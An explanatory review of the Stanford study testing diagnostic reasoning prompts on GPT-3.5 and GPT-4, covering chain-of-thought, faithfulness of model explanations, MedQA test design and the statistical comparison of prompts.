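# Interpretability of GPT-4 in medical diagnosis: diagnostic reasoning prompts and tests of clinical explanations

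## What it means to explain a language model's diagnosis

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a description of a patient, it can name a likely disease and write out its reasons. A diagnostic reasoning prompt is an instruction, usually with worked examples, that asks the model to give those reasons in a style doctors use, so that a doctor can check the reasoning as well as the answer. Savage, Nayak and colleagues at Stanford (2024) tested such prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine*. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and newer models have since overtaken it, but *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the GPT family among the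 most widely used models in research on diagnosis.

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a test question about a 28-year-old man with blood in his urine who had lived in sub-Saharan Africa until six months earlier. GPT-4 chose schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, from six options. It explained that the disease is common in that region, that it can cause both bleeding and kidney damage, and that the laboratory results fitted. It then rejected the other options one by one, saying, for example, that malacoplakia, an inflammatory condition of the urinary tract, is rare and that reflux of urine towards the kidneys usually affects children.

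A doctor can check much of this explanation against a textbook, but she cannot see whether the travel history led to the answer. The answer may have come from the blood count instead. Eosinophils, which often rise in parasitic infections, made up 5% of the man's white cells, and the explanation did not mention them. Or the question may have been in GPT-4's training data. Nori and colleagues looked for signs that the model had memorised the examination material and found none, but they stressed that their method could miss memorised text. They also warned that experts must review anything the model produces in such a session.

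### How the model comes to write reasons

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that second stage, people compare candidate answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, a type of neural network common in language models, but gave no further details of its architecture or size and said very little about its training data. Outsiders have therefore had to study GPT-4 mostly through its inputs and outputs.

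The prompt contains the instruction, the patient's details and any examples. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of solved examples, which the model imitates without any retraining. The model computes each new token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so reasons can influence an answer only if they are written before it. In the schistosomiasis case, GPT-4 named the disease first and dismissed the five alternatives afterwards, so the written process of elimination did not produce its choice.

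The idea of putting reasons first comes from work on arithmetic. Earlier researchers had trained models on worked solutions, which are expensive to collect. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough. In one question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Such step-by-step text is called a chain of thought. It raised accuracy only in very large models, with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and it helped most on harder problems.

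When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning to after the answer, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell to about the level of ordinary prompting, so writing the steps first seemed to help the model reach the right answer. They also read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a correct answer and found that 48 were sound, while two had reached the right number by coincidence. They called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached its answer, but they left open whether the network is actually "reasoning".

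Researchers applied the method to medicine within months. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, whose first version dates from July 2022, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) tested InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, with the general cue "Let's think step by step" and 29 variations. One variation asked the model to derive the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Another asked for a Bayesian approach. The medical cues tested in full did not significantly outperform the general one. Each cue was a single sentence, whereas the Stanford prompts also showed the model examples of each style.

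### The four styles of reasoning

Savage and colleagues used the same patients in their examples of each style, which makes the styles easy to compare. One patient is an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless and drowsy shortly after surgery for a broken hip and has petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding) on her chest. The diagnosis is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels.

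Reasoning by differential diagnosis starts with a list of possible diagnoses and narrows it. For this woman, the list includes a blood clot in the lung, fat embolism, a heart attack, blood loss, a severe allergic reaction and a drug reaction, and the petechiae favour fat embolism. Intuitive reasoning matches a pattern, here petechiae, confusion, breathlessness and recent surgery, directly to the disease that usually produces it. Analytic reasoning works from the mechanism of disease. Surgery on a large bone releases fat from the marrow. The fat inflames the capillaries, causing the petechiae, and blocks vessels in the brain and lungs, causing the confusion and breathlessness.

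Bayesian reasoning attaches numbers. It begins with a pre-test probability, the chance of the disease before a finding is taken into account, and updates it to a post-test probability. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a finding in people with the disease divided by its frequency in people without it. In the Stanford example, the probability of fat embolism starts at 0.05% and rises to 5% with the petechiae, 10% with the confusion and 60% with the recent surgery. The example doesn't give likelihood ratios, but they follow from Bayes' rule. The first step implies that petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with fat embolism as in other patients, and the later steps imply ratios of about 2.1 and 13.5. To check the reasoning, a doctor has to ask whether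 those ratios are realistic and whether the findings overlap, because overlapping evidence gets counted twice.

The direction of the inference matters too. Diagnosis goes from a symptom to the disease that best explains it, which logicians call abduction. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, give the example that 80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs, which goes from disease to symptom. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, an eLife review of how medical language models reason, class the Stanford prompts as deductive, meaning that the conclusion follows with certainty from the premises. That label is hard to defend, because their own medical example of abduction is a patient whose symptoms suggest either of two diseases, which is the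 start of a differential diagnosis.

### Four questions that "explained" runs together

Asking whether a model can explain its diagnosis combines at least four questions:

- Is the answer right?
- Is the rationale, the written explanation, medically sound?
- Did the stated reasons produce the answer?
- Does the rationale help a doctor decide?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Liévin and colleagues had a medical expert read 50 chains of thought from InstructGPT. Of the 16 that ended in a correct answer, two contained a faulty reasoning step. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 20 contained at least one correct step. Accuracy and soundness were clearly related in this small sample, but a reader could not safely infer sound reasoning from a right answer, or a right answer from one sensible passage.

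An explanation can give sound reasons for a diagnosis without showing how the model reached it, and this is hard to detect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) supplied the terms that most later work uses. They called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They regarded faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read must leave something out. They considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, because the reader then trusts a process that did not take place.

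A language model's explanation of its diagnosis may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification composed for an answer the model reached in some other way. Nori and colleagues unintentionally illustrated this risk when they told GPT-4 that a medical student had chosen malacoplakia and asked why she might have done so. The researchers had invented the student, but GPT-4 offered four reasons, including that she had fixed on the blood in the urine and had given too much weight to the laboratory results. A model that can write convincing reasons for a choice nobody made can presumably do the same for its own choices, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a diagnosis.

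Training may encourage explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes language models' explanations of themselves as "plausible by default", and suggests that learning from human feedback could work against faithfulness, because people can reward an explanation for being clear and convincing but can't see the computation it is meant to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that human judgement measures only plausibility, since anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Likewise, approval from a panel of senior physicians can establish that a rationale is good medicine, but not that it describes how the model reached its diagnosis.

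Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Patients' and specialists' ratings of the same text therefore measure different things.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of its input. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system worked. So a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with explanations than without them would show that the explanations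 help, but it would not test whether they are faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, yet they also recommend reading a model's explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how it reached its conclusion. Both positions make sense, because the value of an unfaithful explanation to a doctor depends on how the doctor uses it. A doctor who checks every claim against the patient's chart can benefit from a good argument whatever its origin. But if the doctor reads that the model relied on the travel history and concludes that it will handle the next traveller equally well, the statement needs to be true.

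Researchers do not always keep these questions separate. Sim and Chen group evaluations of medical models by whether they score the conclusion, grade the rationale, examine the model's internal workings, or question the model interactively. They found few studies that went beyond the conclusion. But they also treat understanding a model's reasoning as equivalent to explainable AI, and they say several models have "built-in interpretability" because these print their reasoning along with the answer. This assumes the printed reasoning is faithful, but their own review describes cases in which a model's written steps supported one option and the model then selected another.

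In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) treat the correctness of an answer, the quality of the written reasoning and its faithfulness as separate things to measure. They call faithfulness the weakest area, and identified a single clinical study that tested it by removing parts of the reasoning. Their companion paper, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), uses the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for what a response shows, as opposed to the process behind it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives some support for this distinction, reporting that correct answers to medical questions often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

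### What the Stanford study meant by interpretability

Savage and colleagues' claim that their prompts provide interpretability depends on how they define it. They call a model interpretable if a person can "explore qualitative relationships between inputs and outputs". They took this definition from Joyce and colleagues, who listed it as the last of three criteria and required a model to meet only one. The other two are stricter. One requires that someone can describe the computation that turns inputs into outputs, and the other that the model's parameters have a clinical meaning.

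Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, meets all three. It multiplies each finding x by a weight β, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

Each weight translates directly into an odds ratio, which doctors know how to read, and the calculation itself is the explanation. Nothing comparable exists for GPT-4, which leaves the third criterion. Joyce and colleagues expected this criterion to be the fallback for most complex models.

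They had in mind, however, a tool that lets a clinician add or remove a symptom and see how the probability of a diagnosis changes, which researchers call a perturbation test. For the man with blood in his urine, the doctor would delete his years in sub-Saharan Africa and ask again. If the answer changed, the doctor would know that it depended on the travel history, regardless of the reasons given in the rationale. Under the Stanford proposal, the doctor instead reads the rationale and judges from its facts and logic whether the diagnosis is likely to be correct. The doctor then relies on GPT-4's description of the link between finding and disease, without having observed that link.

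The definition is therefore weaker than faithfulness, since a rationale could satisfy it and still be entirely a post-hoc rationalisation. Savage and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have explained its diagnoses afterwards in whatever format the prompt requested. Their practical claim can still hold, because a doctor can use a rationale to help spot a wrong diagnosis as long as errors in the text are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers can check this by counting errors, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

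## The diagnostic reasoning prompts and how they were tested

Savage and colleagues wrote five prompts, one for an ordinary chain of thought and one for each of the four clinical styles, and compared the diagnoses that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave with each. Each prompt contains an instruction, then two example questions, each with a short rationale that ends in a diagnosis, and then the case to solve. Only the instruction and the two rationales differ between prompts.

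*Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning* (Wu, Chen and Chen, 2023) had already tested a differential diagnosis prompt with two worked examples. It reported a 15% improvement in diagnostic accuracy over ordinary prompting. The model played a doctor questioning a patient. After each reply, it ranked the possible diseases and used the ranking to choose its next question, so the ranking affected which evidence it collected. The Stanford prompts give the model the whole case at once, so nothing in the task forces it to use the list it writes.

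### The five prompts

The first example patient is the 80-year-old woman with fat embolism. She broke her hip the day before, and the operation went smoothly. Besides breathlessness, drowsiness and petechiae, she now has a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 135 and a dangerously low oxygen saturation of 81%. The second patient is a 55-year-old man with fever, a dry cough and severe chest pain two months after a heart attack. His doctor hears a scratching sound over the heart, and his electrocardiogram (ECG) shows a change called ST elevation in most leads. He has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can follow a heart attack.

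The traditional prompt instructs the model to "provide a step-by-step deduction that identifies the correct response". Its rationales list a few findings and then name the disease. The woman's rationale has three short statements about her surgery, her petechiae and her need for oxygen, then names fat embolism without explaining why these findings suggest it. The man's rationale explains a little more by stating that new chest pain after a heart attack suggests a heart problem.

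The differential diagnosis prompt instructs the model to "use step by step deduction to create a differential diagnosis" and then to deduce the correct response in the same way. In both rationales, the model lists six candidates before choosing one. Only this prompt lets a doctor see what else the model should have considered. But in the woman's case, the model gives only one reason for its choice, the petechiae, and doesn't explain why a blood clot in the lung is less likely, although clots are a well-known cause of sudden breathlessness after hip surgery.

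The intuitive prompt is an instruction to deduce the response step by step using "symptom, signs, and laboratory disease associations", but each rationale is a single sentence linking a cluster of findings to a disease, followed by the diagnosis. A reader can quickly check the rationale against a textbook description, but it doesn't include alternative diagnoses or a mechanism.

With the analytic prompt, the model has to "deduce the physiologic or biochemical pathophysiology of the patient", the bodily process behind the illness, and identify the correct response step by step. This produces the fullest account of the woman, and the only one that explains her fast pulse. The account shows that fat embolism could cause her findings, but it does not rule out other diseases. A clot in the lung, for example, would also explain the pulse and the breathlessness.

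The Bayesian prompt tells the model to "create a prior probability" (also called a pre-test probability), update it with new information from the history, and use the resulting posterior, or post-test, probability to determine the diagnosis. The woman's rationale lets a doctor see how much weight each finding carries, but it follows only fat embolism and gives no probabilities for competing diseases. The man's rationale has an error in its last step, which gives 55% as the probability of a heart attack when the disease under discussion is Dressler syndrome. This error was in the prompt every time the models received it.

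The table shows what each rationale uses from the woman's case.

| | Traditional | Differential | Intuitive | Analytic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent surgery | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Petechiae | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Breathing difficulty | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Confusion or drowsiness | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Fast pulse | no | no | no | yes | no |
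| Fever | no | no | no | no | no |
| Competing diagnoses | none | five | none | none | none |

All ten rationales give evidence for the right answer, and none uses a finding to rule out a wrong one. For example, the man's blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was normal, which counts against a second heart attack. No rationale mentions this result, even though the differential diagnosis version lists a heart attack among its candidates.

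GPT-4 went beyond these examples. In their August 2023 preprint, Savage and colleagues printed both models' responses to a test question about a 30-year-old woman who developed a cough after hiking in Mississippi and had a fungus in fluid washed from her lungs. GPT-4 reached the correct diagnosis, histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common in that region, with all five prompts. In its differential diagnosis rationale, it explained why another fungal disease fitted poorly, and in its analytic rationale, it described how the fungus changes form at body temperature. GPT-3.5 missed histoplasmosis every time, and its analytic rationale was a single sentence that described no mechanism. This is one case that the researchers selected, but it shows that a model can fail to reason in the style it was prompted to use.

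### Choosing the wording

Savage and colleagues at Stanford settled on these instructions by trial and error, using 95 questions that they kept separate from the test set. The preprint lists four to six versions for each clinical style and, for most versions, how many of the 95 questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The team concluded that prompts worked better when they encouraged step-by-step reasoning without dictating the steps, and when they asked for one style at a time.

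The results for the analytic prompts are the clearest evidence for letting the model choose its own reasoning steps. The chosen instruction scored 40. The same instruction without the words "step by step" scored 30, and three versions that told the model how to go through the evidence scored between 30 and 33. In the other styles, the wording often made little difference. All six intuitive versions scored 38 or 39, and a one-sentence differential diagnosis prompt and a long numbered procedure both scored 33.

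The advice to use one style at a time has weaker support. A version that asked for a differential diagnosis and then analytic reasoning scored 35, below the chosen prompt's 40. But it lacked the words "step by step", and it scored five questions higher than the otherwise identical analytic instruction that also lacked them. The best of the rejected Bayesian versions, which scored 41, combined a differential diagnosis with Bayesian inference.

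Scores on 95 questions are also imprecise. If a prompt's true accuracy is 40%, the standard deviation of its score is √(95 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about five questions. Using the same questions for every prompt removes some of this noise, but a gap of one or two questions is still weak evidence that one prompt is better.

A larger limitation is that all the development scores came from GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 received wording selected for a weaker model. The long procedures that GPT-3.5 handled badly might have suited GPT-4. The GPT-4 results therefore describe these particular prompts rather than the best that each style could achieve. The preprint lists no alternative versions of the traditional prompt, so the tuning, if it had any effect, probably favoured the clinical styles.

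The choice of example questions may have mattered less. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, GPT-4 scored 82.3% on four-option MedQA questions with examples that clinicians selected and 81.4% with random ones. But that comparison measured only accuracy, and the Stanford examples also had to demonstrate a style.

### The test questions

Most of the cases came from MedQA, a dataset that Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled from real and mock medical licensing examinations (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020). It includes 12,723 questions in English. One describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday, and offers four possible causes: the bacteria responsible for chlamydia, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the autoimmune disease lupus.

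Savage and colleagues deleted the answer options and had the models name the diagnosis. They kept only questions from Steps 2 and 3 of the US examination, because Step 1 relies heavily on memorised facts. They also kept only questions that ask for a diagnosis, which simplified the prompts and suited the open format. For example, one MedQA question describes a man with the nerve disease ALS and asks which of five items is associated with its cause. Without the options, it would be hard to tell what sort of answer was wanted. The final test set had 518 questions.

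Deleting the answer options makes the test harder to pass by elimination. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* shows how much options can help. A text-only version of GPT-4 correctly answered roughly 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to an image it could not see, often by reasoning from the text and using test-taking strategies. Options also help current models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on three sets of medical examination questions, including MedQA, and found that mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options.

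Removing the answer options probably lowers accuracy less on diagnosis questions than on most others. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy on diagnosis fell only from 91.2% to 84.2% without options, while it correctly answered just 51.2% of the open questions about patient management. The Stanford team tested only diagnosis, a task on which GPT-4 was comparatively strong.

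The questions were also public. Jin and colleagues took the US questions from question-bank websites and described all their material as "freely accessible online". OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may have included many of the questions with their answers. The earlier search found no sign of memorisation in GPT-4, but it covered official examination material, much of it behind a paywall, so it is weaker evidence about MedQA.

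Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had already seen the questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. When the models answered without options, they scored 14.5 percentage points higher on average on the questions they could reconstruct. Memorisation is one explanation, but a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. In the multiple-choice test, models could not reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly, so memorisation is unlikely to account for most of the score. The study did not test GPT-4.

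If GPT-4 had memorized some answers, this would inflate its accuracy under every prompt. It would also make the prompts look more alike than they are, because GPT-4 could give a memorized answer with any style of reasoning.

Savage and colleagues also ran a harder test using the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each article describes a real patient, then gives an expert's analysis and the diagnosis. They took the 310 most recent cases and excluded ten that lacked a definite diagnosis or were too long for GPT-4 to process. They tested only GPT-4, using versions of the traditional chain-of-thought prompt and the differential diagnosis prompt, which had been its most accurate clinical style on MedQA. The study did not test intuitive, analytic or Bayesian reasoning on these cases.

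### Running the two models

The researchers reached both models through OpenAI's programming interface, but they did not run them in the same way. For GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003) they used self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had introduced. Instead of accepting a single chain of thought, the user has the model write several, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the most common final answer. If the model produces m answers a₁ to aₘ, the method selects the answer a that maximises

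Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when answer i is a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning behind it is that correct solutions tend to agree, while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or option letters. Free-text diagnoses are harder to count. In the Mississippi case, GPT-3.5 answered "Valley fever" to one prompt and "coccidioidomycosis" to another, which are two names for the same disease. A simple count would treat them as different answers. *Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (2022) describes the software that the Stanford team used, which can generate several responses and select the majority answer. Voting may well have helped GPT-3.5 less on open diagnoses than it helped PaLM on arithmetic.

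GPT-4 gave one response per question, because the software did not yet support voting among several responses for it. The comparison between the two models is therefore uneven, probably in GPT-3.5's favour, which makes GPT-4's large lead more convincing. Comparisons between prompts are fairer, since each model used the same procedure for all five. But a single response leaves more to chance than a vote, and some of GPT-4's answers might have changed on a second run. Technical errors also removed 20 of GPT-4's test questions, leaving 498.

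Voting also limits interpretability when a program prints only one rationale beside the majority answer. The doctor can't tell whether the other lines of reasoning reached the same diagnosis for different reasons or reached a different diagnosis.

### Grading the answers

Four of the study's five authors, three senior specialists in internal medicine and one doctor in training, graded the diagnoses. Two graded each response without seeing certain information, and a third decided when they disagreed. They credited any diagnosis they judged to be as correct and as specific as the official answer, checking medical reference works when necessary. Under this rule "fungal pneumonia", which GPT-3.5 twice gave in the Mississippi case, should fail because histoplasmosis is more specific.

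The graders rarely disagreed. They gave the same mark to 97% of GPT-3.5's MedQA responses and 99% of GPT-4's. Because two people will sometimes agree by luck, the team also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-3.5 answered about 43% of the questions correctly across the five prompts. Two graders who each marked 43% of answers correct at random would agree about 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57² ≈ 0.51). The actual graders agreed 97% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.94, close to the reported 0.93. For GPT-4, kappa was 0.98.

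High agreement shows that the graders applied the rule consistently, but they could still have shared a bias. All four had a stake in the prompts, and the team had predicted that the clinical styles would beat the traditional one. The paper calls the graders "blinded" but does not specify what they could not see. If they read the full responses, they could have recognised a Bayesian one by its percentages. Independent graders would have removed this concern, but the results give little sign of favouritism, because GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with two of the clinical prompts and GPT-4 did not do significantly better with any.

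### Comparing the prompts

Every prompt faced the same questions, so the team compared them with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. Questions that both prompts got right, or both got wrong, cannot show which prompt is better, and the test ignores them. It looks only at the questions where the results differ. If b is the number that only the first prompt got right and c the number that only the second got right, the simplest version of the test calculates

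χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the prompts were equally good, b and c should be about equal, like the numbers of heads and tails in a run of coin tosses. The p-value is the probability that equally good prompts would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose two prompts give different results on 70 of GPT-4's 498 questions, and GPT-4 is correct on 40 of these with one prompt and on the other 30 with the other. Then χ² is 100/70, or about 1.4, and p is about 0.23. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance in almost a quarter of such experiments, so it is poor evidence that one prompt is better.

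The team compared four clinical prompts with the traditional one for each model. Each comparison at the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 adds another chance of a false positive, and with four independent tests the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The team therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/4 = 0.0125. This brings the overall probability back to about 5%.

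The stricter threshold also makes real differences easier to miss. In the example above, one prompt would have to get at least 46 of the 70 disputed questions right to reach significance, a lead of 4.4 percentage points over the whole test. A lead of two or three points could easily go undetected.

GPT-3.5 answered 42% of the questions correctly with the Bayesian prompt and 46% with the traditional one (p = 0.02). The preprint counted this as a significant drop because its threshold was 0.05. The journal version used a threshold of 0.0125, so the drop was no longer significant. Its confidence intervals are also about a quarter wider than the preprint's, which is the expected difference between 95% and 98.75% intervals.

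## What changing the prompt does to the answer

Savage and colleagues predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would diagnose more accurately with the clinical prompts than with the traditional chain of thought. No clinical prompt produced a statistically significant gain in either model. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with two of the four. GPT-4 scored about the same with three and somewhat lower with the fourth, the Bayesian prompt. The table gives all the results, with differences from the traditional prompt in percentage points.

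| Model and cases | Prompt | Correct | Difference (confidence interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 518 MedQA questions | Traditional | 46% | – | – |
| | Intuitive | 48% | +1.7 (−2.5 to +5.9) | 0.4 |
| | Analytic | 40% | −6.0 (−11 to −1.5) | 0.001 |
| | Differential | 38% | −8.9 (−14 to −3.4) | <0.001 |
| | Bayesian | 42% | −4.4 (−9.1 to +0.2) | 0.02 |
| GPT-4, 498 MedQA questions | Traditional | 76% | – | – |
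| | Intuitive | 77% | +0.8 (−3.6 to +5.2) | 0.73 |
| | Analytic | 78% | +1.6 (−2.4 to +5.6) | 0.35 |
| | Differential | 78% | +2.2 (−2.3 to +6.7) | 0.24 |
| | Bayesian | 72% | −3.4 (−9.1 to +1.2) | 0.07 |
| GPT-4, 300 journal cases | Traditional | 38% | – | – |
| | Differential | 34% | −4.2 (−11.4 to +2.1) | 0.09 |

The intervals are consistent with a 98.75% confidence level. The paper labels the interval for the journal cases as 95%, but given the p-value, a true 95% interval would be narrower.

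Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 29 to 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the examination questions, depending on the prompt. The gap was widest with the differential diagnosis and analytic prompts, the two that significantly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. Savage and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 could not imitate these more advanced forms of reasoning and still reach the right diagnosis. The intuitive prompt, which asks for the least writing, did not measurably lower GPT-3.5's accuracy.

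GPT-3.5 scored 31% without worked examples or an instruction to reason. The 15-point rise to 46% therefore combines the effects of reasoning and examples, and probably of voting among several responses, which the paper mentions only for the chain-of-thought prompts. The paper reports no such baseline for GPT-4, so its results don't show whether any kind of written reasoning improved GPT-4's diagnoses.

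### What "no significant difference" leaves open

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 can mimic clinical reasoning "without sacrificing diagnostic accuracy". The confidence intervals are more informative here than a non-significant p-value, because they show how large a loss of accuracy the data can rule out. A non-significant p-value is not enough to establish the claim, since a study with too few questions would find no significant difference even between a good prompt and a bad one.

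On the examination questions, the intervals for the intuitive, analytic and differential diagnosis prompts have lower limits of −3.6, −2.4 and −2.3 points. A loss of more than four points is therefore unlikely with these three prompts, which supports the abstract's claim reasonably well. The support is weaker for the Bayesian prompt, whose interval includes a loss of nine points, or about 45 of the 498 questions. On the journal cases, the loss with the differential diagnosis prompt could be as large as 11 points.

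The upper limits of the intervals are also compatible with gains of five or six points for the three better styles, so the benefit that the team predicted may exist but have gone undetected. The differential diagnosis prompt scored slightly above the traditional one on examination questions and slightly below it on journal cases. The intervals for both differences include zero, so the results don't show that the style suits easy cases better than hard ones. Halving the width of the interval for examination questions would take about 2,000 questions, because the width shrinks with the square root of their number.

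To show that two prompts are equivalent, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using photographs and short histories of patients with mouth lesions. The model's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 49% of cases with a direct prompt, 55% when it was told to reason silently step by step, and 49% when it was told to criticise its own provisional answer. None of these differences was significant. But the interval for silent reasoning against the direct prompt ran from −11 to +24 points, far outside the five-point margin they had set, so the study showed neither a difference between these two prompts nor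 their equivalence.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports 300 cases and a six-point difference between the prompts, but the prompts disagreed on only six cases, four one way and two the other. That net difference of two cases would equal six points in a sample of about 33. The paper also calls the prompting strategy "a core determinant" of diagnostic accuracy, which its tests do not support.

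### Why GPT-4 might not have benefited

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why the clinical prompts did not improve GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 may work so differently from a doctor that a doctor's strategies don't help it. It may reach its diagnosis in some other way and then write a rationale in the requested format. Or it may already have been getting as much as possible out of the vignettes (short written case descriptions).

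The idea of a ceiling is the easiest to test because others can try to solve the same cases from the same text. GPT-4's 38% on the journal cases was probably well below any such limit. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) puts the accuracy of modern models on complex case benchmarks at 60–70%, and tested five of them on cases from the same journal. The cases and grading were not identical to Stanford's, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the text contained more information than GPT-4 could use. A ceiling is more plausible for the examination questions, where GPT-4 scored 76% with the traditional prompt. But it can't explain GPT-3.5's results, since GPT-3.5 had room to gain at least 30 percentage points on those questions and still did not significantly improve.

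Another check would be to run each question many times. If GPT-4 names the right disease in some runs but not others, the question probably contains enough information, and a better prompt could in principle make the right answer more frequent.

Testing for post-hoc rationalisation requires changing the reasoning itself. If researchers replace the list of candidate diagnoses with a misleading one and GPT-4 still gives the same answer, the list did not determine the answer.

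The idea that GPT-4 works differently from a doctor is harder to test because it predicts little. It would gain support if the clinical steps brought no benefit even though GPT-4 had room to improve and its answers depended on the written steps. It overlaps with post-hoc rationalisation too, since a model that chooses a diagnosis before writing its reasons is already working differently from a doctor who follows the steps. The paper also assumes that these strategies would improve a doctor's accuracy, but no doctors answered the questions with and without them.

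The traditional prompt may also have been too similar to the clinical ones. It told GPT-4 to reason step by step but not how, so GPT-4 could already list alternatives or discuss mechanisms, and a prompt asking for a differential diagnosis would add little.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in mathematics and logic. Researchers usually calculate the benefit of a chain of thought by comparing it with a direct answer, but only four of the 20 published comparisons the team examined kept the model from reasoning in its direct answer. The team therefore used two kinds of direct answer. In one, they asked the model for only its final answer. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and cut it off a few words later. The most accurate model they tested was a commercial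 one with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought added 2.7 points to its score compared with the first kind of direct answer and 16.0 points compared with the second. When asked for only the final answer, the model wrote long answers to 79% of the questions.

The Stanford team published all of GPT-4's responses, so anyone could count how many of its traditional rationales already contain a differential diagnosis. If most do, the study compared two very similar kinds of reasoning.

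### Later prompts modelled on clinical reasoning

Wu and colleagues' 2023 dialogue experiment seems to contradict the Stanford results. Both teams used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, but asking for a differential diagnosis raised accuracy by 15% in the dialogues and lowered it by 8.9 points at Stanford.

Part of the reason is that the ordinary prompt in the dialogues contained no reasoning, while the Stanford team compared the differential diagnosis prompt with another chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-3.5 still scored higher with the differential diagnosis prompt (38%) than without any reasoning (31%), although the examples and voting probably contributed to the gain.

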